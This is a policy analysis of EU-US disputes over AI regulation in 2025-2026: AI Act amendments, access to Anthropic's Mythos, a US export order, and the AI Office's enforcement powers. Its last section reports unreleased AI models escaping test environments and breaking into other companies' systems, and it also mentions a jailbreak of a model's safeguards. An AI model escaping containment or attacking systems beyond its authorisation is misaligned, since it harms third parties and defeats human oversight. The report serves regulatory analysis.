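The American government opposed AI rules mostly through speeches and letters, and used tariff threats and visa bans mainly in disputes about platforms and taxes. This difference may reflect timing rather than weaker objections to the AI Act, since the Commission was already fining platforms but could not yet fine providers of general-purpose models. Trump's August threat covered rules "designed to harm or discriminate against American technology", as quoted by PYMNTS, a description he could easily apply to the AI Act.

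The EU conceded little in writing. Its only specific promise on digital rules in the August trade statement was that it would not charge large websites for using European telecoms networks.

### What the EU changed in the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first major amendment to the AI Act. "Simplification is not deregulation," an official told reporters, according to China Daily (2025). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

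| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
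| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the new dates for high-risk systems the most important change in practice. If Larkmoor sells a tool that ranks job applicants, it gets 16 more months to meet the high-risk rules for that tool, but no extra time to test its frontier model or protect it from theft.

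The extra time for marking AI-generated content applies only to systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). TechRound reported that an early draft of the amendment would have gone further and delayed fines for breaking the transparency rules until August 2027.

The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's powers. When one company provides both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the Office now supervises the system too, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. Larkmoor would answer to the same regulator for its model and its chatbot. Alexandra Geese, a Green MEP, thought this could improve enforcement against the biggest companies, but worried that the Office was not independent enough of the Commission's wider policy aims. The American threats make her worry more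 serious, because the Commission also negotiates with Washington over tariffs.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

Lawmakers added the ban on sexual deepfakes to the Commission's proposal after the Grok scandal of January 2026. The ban applies to a provider that intends its system to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material. It also applies if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system and the provider has no reasonable safeguards to prevent this. An ordinary image generator can therefore break the rule even if its developer never intended that use.

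The European Parliament and Council list safeguards a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A developer could limit an output filter to Europe much more easily than a change to the training data.

The ban covers images of adults only if they are realistic and show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok images showed people in underwear or swimwear, so the ban would miss some of the material that prompted it.

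### Who wanted the delay?

*EU considers weakening landmark AI Act* (Nolan, 2025) and *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (The Irish Times, 2025) relay a Financial Times report that linked the proposal to pressure from the American government and large technology companies. A senior EU official told the Financial Times that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act and other digital laws. According to TechRound, Europeans feared that strict rules could lead the United States to limit cooperation on intelligence or defence. The Commission denied that the United States had any say in its plans.

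American companies were lobbying. Besliu (2025), in *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shake-Up?*, describes a campaign for simpler digital rules by a trade association whose members include Apple, Meta and Amazon. But she counts 56 European AI companies, including Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, that had publicly asked the Commission to pause and simplify parts of the Act. Denmark and Germany wanted a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, while the Netherlands preferred clearer guidance on enforcement. More than 120 civil society groups opposed the whole package.

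The lack of technical standards is the best explanation for the delay to the high-risk rules. Companies were supposed to show compliance mainly by following harmonised standards, which the standards bodies had not finished. The European Parliament and Council give this as a reason in the amendment, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The technical problem was real, although politicians may prefer a technical explanation for a political concession. Slaughter and May found that the standards were still missing after the original deadline had passed.

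American pressure explains the content of the amendment less well. In April 2025 the US government had objected specifically to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and American companies build most of the leading models. Yet the Omnibus neither delayed nor weakened the safety duties for general-purpose models, and its new ban on deepfakes hurt an American company that was already complaining about EU law. The pressure probably made European politicians more willing to reopen the Act. It may also have affected how strictly the Commission planned to enforce the rules, which would not appear in the text of a law.

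### Europe asks for Mythos

In spring 2026 European officials wanted to use an American AI model that its developer would not give them. This problem was more urgent than American AI's compliance with the Act.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Selected organisations received it under the Project Glasswing programme so they could find and repair their own flaws before attackers had similar tools. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) mentions Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among them. The Next Web reports that the model found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in its first month in the programme.

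Britain got better access to the model than the EU. The first partners were mostly American, but Anthropic also let AISI test it, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. AISI found that the model completed more than 70 per cent of expert-level cybersecurity tasks. AISI already had staff for this work and a working relationship with Anthropic from earlier tests.

No EU institution had access to Mythos. Euro area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states asked for it after learning that Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments rely on. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen asking for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing short notice.

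LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed at that hearing that her talks with Anthropic had not produced access either. The Commission could only ask for access until the Office's enforcement powers began in August, but a spokesman said it would then make sure to get access if needed.

Even with access, the AI Office would have had limited capacity to use it. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told Parliament the Office had more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its safety unit. The experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in that unit.

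In May OpenAI's lead negotiator, the former British chancellor George Osborne, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new OpenAI model with similar abilities. He said the company wanted to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves. The offer also gave OpenAI a chance to look more cooperative than its main competitor to a regulator that would soon be able to fine both of them.

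Three weeks later Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU body to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. They were still negotiating when the American government intervened.

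### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on one new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the American government learned of it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Lutnick, that forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

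The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent these letters to American makers of chips and chip equipment about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign customer.

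It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who work for Anthropic. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as sending it to that person's home country, which is called a "deemed export".

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the product had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

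Anthropic argued that the danger was minor. In later tests it found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. If so, the order kept an American product from Europeans while attackers could still get the ability that worried the government from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It had also told the public for two months that Mythos was too dangerous to release, which made it harder to object when the government took the same view.

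Some observers suspected a political motive. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

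### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports that foreign military intelligence services might use, and it names particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

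It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a customer's question. A customer in Lyon types a question and receives text, but the model's parameters stay on a server. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no underlying technology is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

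Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from the department: that remote access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because it lets a foreign developer distil a model into one of its own. But the export rules treat ordinary software more leniently. The rule on deemed exports does not cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though someone can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

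An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. Members of Congress had also questioned the order. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, calls it a significant new use of export powers. The department withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit began.

The legal doubts gave Anthropic little protection at the time. It could have kept serving customers and argued later that access was not an export, but its managers would have risked prosecution. A developer with its head office, staff and computers in the United States obeys an order like this first, even if a court might later overturn it.

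### How access returned

Europe first responded by complaining. Virkkunen wrote on 15 June that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk," according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*. The Commission said that emergency measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners.

Brussels then held talks with the White House about restoring access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The British government asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance". ENISA probably did not lose access to Mythos, although The Next Web lists it among the organisations that did. An ENISA official had confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

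Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the ban.
- On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 was at first available only to the American organisations.

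Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in the first of these letters Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in the second he reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the American government earlier pre-release access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for government tests. Lutnick gave Anthropic's commitments as his reason for lifting the controls. There is no sign that the European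 talks made a difference, since Europeans got Fable 5 back at the same time as Americans and Mythos 5 later than them.

Within three weeks, the US government had led Anthropic to add a safety filter to a frontier product for users everywhere. No EU or British rule had produced a documented change of that kind to a leading model by then. The government did this without an AI safety law, through a letter of doubtful legality about a flaw that may have been trivial.

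### What European authorities have obtained since

On 7 July the Commission published a plan for dealing with AI models that are good at cyberattacks. According to the European Commission (2026), ENISA will help write a blueprint for how European organisations can access such models, and the EU will be able to evaluate them itself in 2027. The blueprint is due by the end of 2026 and will cover what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The plan has no legal force, and the Commission acknowledges in it that access depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions" (quoted in The Record).

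ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency got access five months after Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos and, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), three months after selected partners got Mythos 5.

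OpenAI gave ENISA access to its models much faster. According to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026), ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, AISI did not get that version either. Britain's early advantage therefore did not guarantee it access to each new model.

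The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* overstates the AI Act's role by presenting ENISA's access as one of the first clear examples of the Act at work. ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules for these models, and it got access to Mythos by agreement, through a programme for improving cybersecurity. Anthropic also made its offer two months before the Commission's powers began. The prospect of those powers may have encouraged the offer, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

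### Who can threaten whom

Bradford's theory assumes that a foreign company needs the European market more than Europe needs the company's product. The dispute over Mythos called that assumption into question. European ministers spent the spring asking for Mythos, then protested through the second half of June after its sister product became unavailable. Their reaction would give a developer good reason to doubt that the Commission would itself remove a similar model from the market.

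If the Commission bars Larkmoor's only model, the company loses $300 million a year in EU earnings, but European hospitals and banks also lose a tool they depend on. If Washington imposes an order like the one of 12 June and Larkmoor cannot tell foreigners from Americans, the company loses worldwide income at a rate of $1.2 billion a year. An 18-day shutdown would cost it about $59 million, nearly as much as it spends on EU tests and documents in a year.

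The two governments could also make conflicting demands. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let AI Office officials test Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because most of those officials are foreign nationals under American law. No conflict arose, because the Office could not yet compel access. If one did, Larkmoor would probably obey Washington and risk a European fine.

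So far, the American government has not used export controls on models to punish the EU for its digital rules. Lutnick's stated concern in June was national security, and the order hurt American customers too. But he had already tried to exchange lower steel tariffs for weaker digital rules, and in August 2025 Trump had threatened to withhold chips for similar reasons. European officials therefore have to consider that a trade dispute could prompt a later order. Virkkunen responded to the June order by urging governments to adopt proposals that would favour European suppliers in the most sensitive public contracts for AI and cloud computing.

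The EU still has considerable influence because developers want European revenue. American export controls are not in force, so they do not yet change that. The Commission also has milder options than a ban. A fine would take money from Larkmoor without taking the model away from a hospital in Lyon, so the threat is more believable, though smaller.

Competition between developers also helps. OpenAI approached the Commission while Anthropic was holding back, and Anthropic made its own offer within a month. European governments and companies can favour the developer that gives their authorities better access, and they lose little by doing this while several American models are about equally good. Competition would not help against a US government order that covered all of those developers. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of its next models to a small group of partners at the US government's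 request.

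## August to December 2026: the EU begins to enforce

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. Developers of new models had been subject to the duties in Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act for a year, but until then the Commission could only ask them to cooperate. By early December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, but had not announced any fines, restrictions on models or formal findings that a provider had broken the rules.

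### From a question to a recall

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by lawyers at the American firm Wilson Sonsini. In these talks the Office checks how a provider is meeting its duties and clears up questions. If the talks don't settle its concerns, it can use its formal powers.

The mildest of these is a request for information. Larkmoor could be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, as well as for failing to reply, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the current text of the Act's rules on fines.

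If the documents leave too much open, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can also do this after a warning from the Scientific Panel, the independent scientists who advise it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), in force since 10 August, describes the access the Commission can demand. This can include the model's parameters, its source code and the servers it runs on, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make Larkmoor switch off logs that would record what the testers do. A developer that watched the tests could learn which dangers officials were looking for and fix only those. AISI can't require a developer to accept testing, give this access or switch off its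 logs.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can then require Larkmoor to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and representation, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require Larkmoor to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Larkmoor could therefore delay an order to improve its safeguards by obstructing the evaluation, though obstruction could bring a fine. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a restriction or recall, but a court would probably expect strong evidence before the Commission removed a model that hospitals and banks use.

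Before requiring a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue". For example, if Larkmoor offers to protect its model better against theft, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies offer remedies to avoid a finding against them. Such promises could have more influence outside Europe than fines do, because Larkmoor can hardly limit better protection against theft to Europe.

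In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if it sees an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Larkmoor might challenge such an order. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act about procedures for evaluations and fines, and it is unclear whether those provisions also let the Commission create a power to stop sales.

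Before fining Larkmoor, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. Larkmoor then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can normally fine a company within five years of a breach. Each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years from the breach. If Larkmoor fails to report an incident on 1 September 2026, the Commission has until September 2031 to fine it. A request for information in March 2030 would extend that deadline to March 2035. Later requests could not extend it beyond September 2036, unless a court case had paused the time limit. The Commission could therefore hold back a fine during a trade dispute with Washington and impose it later.

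### When a company refuses

Most of these steps depend on the company, because the Commission cannot enter an office in San Francisco.

| Step | What the Commission needs from the company | What it can do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Documents and truthful answers | Fine the company |
| Evaluation | Access to anything the public cannot already use or download | Fine the company and test the public version |
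| Measures to reduce a risk | Changes to the model or its safeguards | Fine the company or order a restriction |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | An end to supply in the EU | Fine the company |
| Fine | Payment | Collect from any assets in the EU |

Even inside the EU, the Commission has weaker investigative powers under the AI Act than under some of its other laws. The law firm Orrick (2024) found that the Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, gives the Commission no direct power to inspect premises, interview people or take statements, except where it takes over the powers of national market surveillance authorities. This exception may explain why the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff, as McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The AI Office now supervises some AI systems as well as models, so it may be able to interview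 Larkmoor's staff about its chatbot but not about the model the chatbot runs on.

If Larkmoor had no assets in the EU and refused to comply, the Commission could fine it but would struggle to collect, because American courts have traditionally declined to enforce other countries' penalties. The Commission could also order Larkmoor to withdraw the model, but an order under Article 93 is directed at the provider, so Larkmoor itself would have to cut off its European users. The Act doesn't clearly let the Commission make internet providers block a general-purpose model, whereas Ofcom can ask a British court to order them to block a website.

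The order would still have some effect. A bank in Paris would probably stop paying for a model that the Commission had ordered off the market, and a European cloud company would hesitate to resell it.

### The size of the threat

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. He also gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or access to a model. That appears to be a mistake, since Article 101 sets the same maximum for every breach it lists.

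A maximum fine of €9 billion, at 3 per cent of turnover, implies that Alphabet's turnover is €300 billion. If a tenth of that came from the EU, Alphabet would lose €30 billion in sales every year by leaving, more than three times the maximum fine. Any company that gets more than 3 per cent of its turnover from the EU would lose more revenue in a year by leaving than it would pay under the largest possible fine.

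But Google could withdraw only its Gemini models and keep selling advertising in Europe. If the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, that advertising revenue raises the maximum fine. The fine could then exceed the annual revenue Google would lose by withdrawing Gemini, if Gemini earns less than €9 billion a year in the EU. However, withdrawing Gemini would not protect Google from a fine for earlier breaches.

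A company that sells only AI is in the opposite position. If Larkmoor's $1.2 billion in yearly earnings is also its turnover, its maximum fine is $36 million. In the earlier example, complying everywhere left Larkmoor with $1.08 billion a year. If it ignored the Act and paid the maximum fine every year, it would have $1.164 billion a year.

Larkmoor's calculation changes once it includes the risk of a restriction. Losing the EU market for a year would cost it $300 million. Let p be the chance that the Commission bars its model for a whole year. Complying everywhere costs $120 million a year, so it is the cheaper choice if 36 + 300p is greater than 120, which is true when p is above 28 per cent.

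Real developers already do much of the required testing, so complying costs them less than it costs Larkmoor. They may also face several fines, or lose customers who don't want a supplier in trouble with the law. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally mount up until a company complies, but sets no rate for them. Still, a fine of 3 per cent of the previous year's turnover is modest for a fast-growing AI company. The threat of losing market access matters more, and European governments had just spent June protesting that they could not use Fable 5.

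### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents some providers. They were titled "Simple request for information", where "simple" probably describes the procedure, since the questions were not simple. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, Euractiv reports.

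Press accounts differ on who received which questions. Borak reported, citing a Commission spokesman, that more than 30 companies had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had told Euractiv that the Commission had put security questions to some developers of the "most advanced" models, and copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the spokesman Thomas Regnier later also described two sets of questions, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency.

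These statements are consistent if "more than 30" is the total, or close to it, and only some of those companies received the security questions. Mätzler supports this reading, saying that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. The Commission has not said how many providers got them. It confirmed the total again on 1 September but named no companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

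In its security questions, the Commission asked how developers protect their models, online and physically, from theft by people or AI systems. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Code of Practice covers all these subjects, so a signatory should have had most of the answers ready.

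The copyright questions were routine follow-ups to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The August requests do not reliably show which companies the Commission suspects of dangerous conduct. Virkkunen said some providers had not received one because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet talking to the AI Office informally, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

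### Models from before August 2025

The EU may not be able to enforce the rules against a developer's oldest models yet, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Lawmakers presumably wanted to give developers time to reconstruct records they didn't have to keep when they trained those models.

If Larkmoor released one model in June 2025 and another in September 2026, the Commission can now fine it for missing safety tests on the second model but not the first. This difference matters more for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, which people can keep using for as long as they like, than for frontier models, which developers replace within months.

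A developer could also try to keep the later deadline by calling each new release an update of an old model. Whether that works depends on how much a model can change before it counts as a new one. The lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor recommend that companies record why they think a model is or isn't covered yet.

### Who would test the models

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament that just over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff worked on safety. The small difference could come from departures or from different definitions of safety staff.

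McNeil reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but did not specify where they would work. If all of them joined the unit, it would roughly double to 74 people, still fewer than the 100 that the Code's experts wanted. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

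Outside experts can make up for part of the shortage. The Commission can choose them through an open call or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

Few people are qualified to test a frontier model, and developers are among their main clients. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict approach would exclude many of the people with the most recent experience, while a lax one would give developers grounds to dispute the results.

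The Commission's own evaluation capacity, promised in its July plan on cyberattacks, is not due until 2027. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* also promised a secure platform by the end of 2026 for testing how AI can be used in cybersecurity. The AI Office was therefore not fully equipped to use its legal powers in the first months of enforcement.

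Britain's AISI has years of practice testing frontier models, and it examined Mythos while the EU's AI Office was still struggling to get access. But developers can refuse AISI, whereas they risk a fine if they refuse the AI Office. By early December the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation of any model, so nobody knew how well its testers would do with full access.

The Office can also learn about breaches from people who know a model well. It opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets firms that build on someone else's model report suspected breaches. If Larkmoor refused to explain its model's limits to the software company in Marseille, that company could complain, but it might hesitate because it depends on Larkmoor for its product.

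### After the requests

On 11 September Regnier told reporters that it was time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen thought the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before, but considered a recall unlikely.

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. The Office thus moved from informal contact to a formal request, the order it had said it would follow.

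The Commission was also still writing its procedures. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft from that month under which each of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, again with a limit of ten years. Operators of models and platforms would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell called on the Commission to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' declarations, such as how much compute they used. The lack of such checks is a serious gap, because the threshold for the safety duties is based on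 compute.

Four months without a fine is not unusual for the Commission. The duties it enforces on the largest online platforms began in August 2023. It opened proceedings against X within months, but it imposed no fines in the first year and took more than two years to fine X €120 million. At that speed, a developer would have replaced a frontier model long before the Commission reached a decision on it. Early orders and binding commitments are therefore likely to matter more than fines for AI safety.

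On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers. It cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations into both companies before the end of the month.

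## July to December 2026: whether the EU law covers models in testing or internal use

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that the companies had still been testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. MLex (2026) reports that another incident, involving OpenAI's models and a German website, came to light around the start of September.

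The AI Act applies to a general-purpose model when its provider places it on the EU market. If the Act does not cover a model before then, the Commission may have no power over these tests, even though one of them affected customers in Europe.

### From talks to an inquiry

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that an official said on 31 July that the Commission was in contact with them and would see whether it had to follow up "more formally". The Commission sent its first formal requests to AI companies in August, and in September its spokesman publicly mentioned the power to recall models when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Whether the Act applies could depend on which versions of the models were available in the EU. Cornelißen reports that the Commission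 would not comment on this.

In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests from the Commission, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in its first requests the Commission asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

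The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. The AI Act's Scientific Panel had warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. The Commission knew about the July incidents because the companies had disclosed them.

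Legally, the Commission had only asked for information, though Euronews called this an investigation. Stanciuc reports that the decision on formal proceedings could be delayed until January.

### What the exemptions for research and testing say

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

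Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He told Euronews it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Act's text mostly supports him. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and recital 97 says that providers' duties apply once a model is on the market.

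The exception for real-world testing probably isn't a way around this. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan a trial on Hugging Face.

A Commission official made a different argument, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

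This resembles the effects test that the Court of Justice accepted for competition law in the Intel case. However, Article 2 has no such test for general-purpose models. It applies if the provider placed the model on the EU market, and a developer whose model breaks into a European server has not supplied the model to anyone. The output rule depends on what happens in the EU, but it covers only AI systems, and it would be odd to say that the victim of a break-in "uses" the intruder's output. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a good reason to have a rule for such cases, but it doesn't show that the Act already has one.

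The Commission has a better argument if the developer later sells the model in Europe. Signatories to the Code of Practice promise to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development before release, and to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large initial training run as the same model, before and after release. A developer that sells one version in Europe could therefore be answerable for how it tested an earlier version elsewhere. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans described a similar theory to Bloomberg, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

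EU judges have accepted this kind of reasoning before, when they applied European animal welfare rules to the part of a cattle transport outside the EU. A developer could still argue that Article 2(8) explicitly exempts testing and that a voluntary code cannot override it. The theory fails if the developer never sells the model, or sells only a successor trained from scratch.

Any fine for the July incidents would also face the objection that they happened before the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August. The Commission could argue that the duty already applied in July and only the power to enforce it is new, but a court might disagree.

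### Four routes for internal models

Developers test unreleased models and also use them for work inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four ways an internal system might come under the Act, all in Article 2(1). Matteo Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

| Route | How internal use could fit | Main difficulty |
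|---|---|---|
| The provider puts a system into service | It supplies the system for its own use in the EU, for example to staff there | The Act applies this term to systems, not to general-purpose models |
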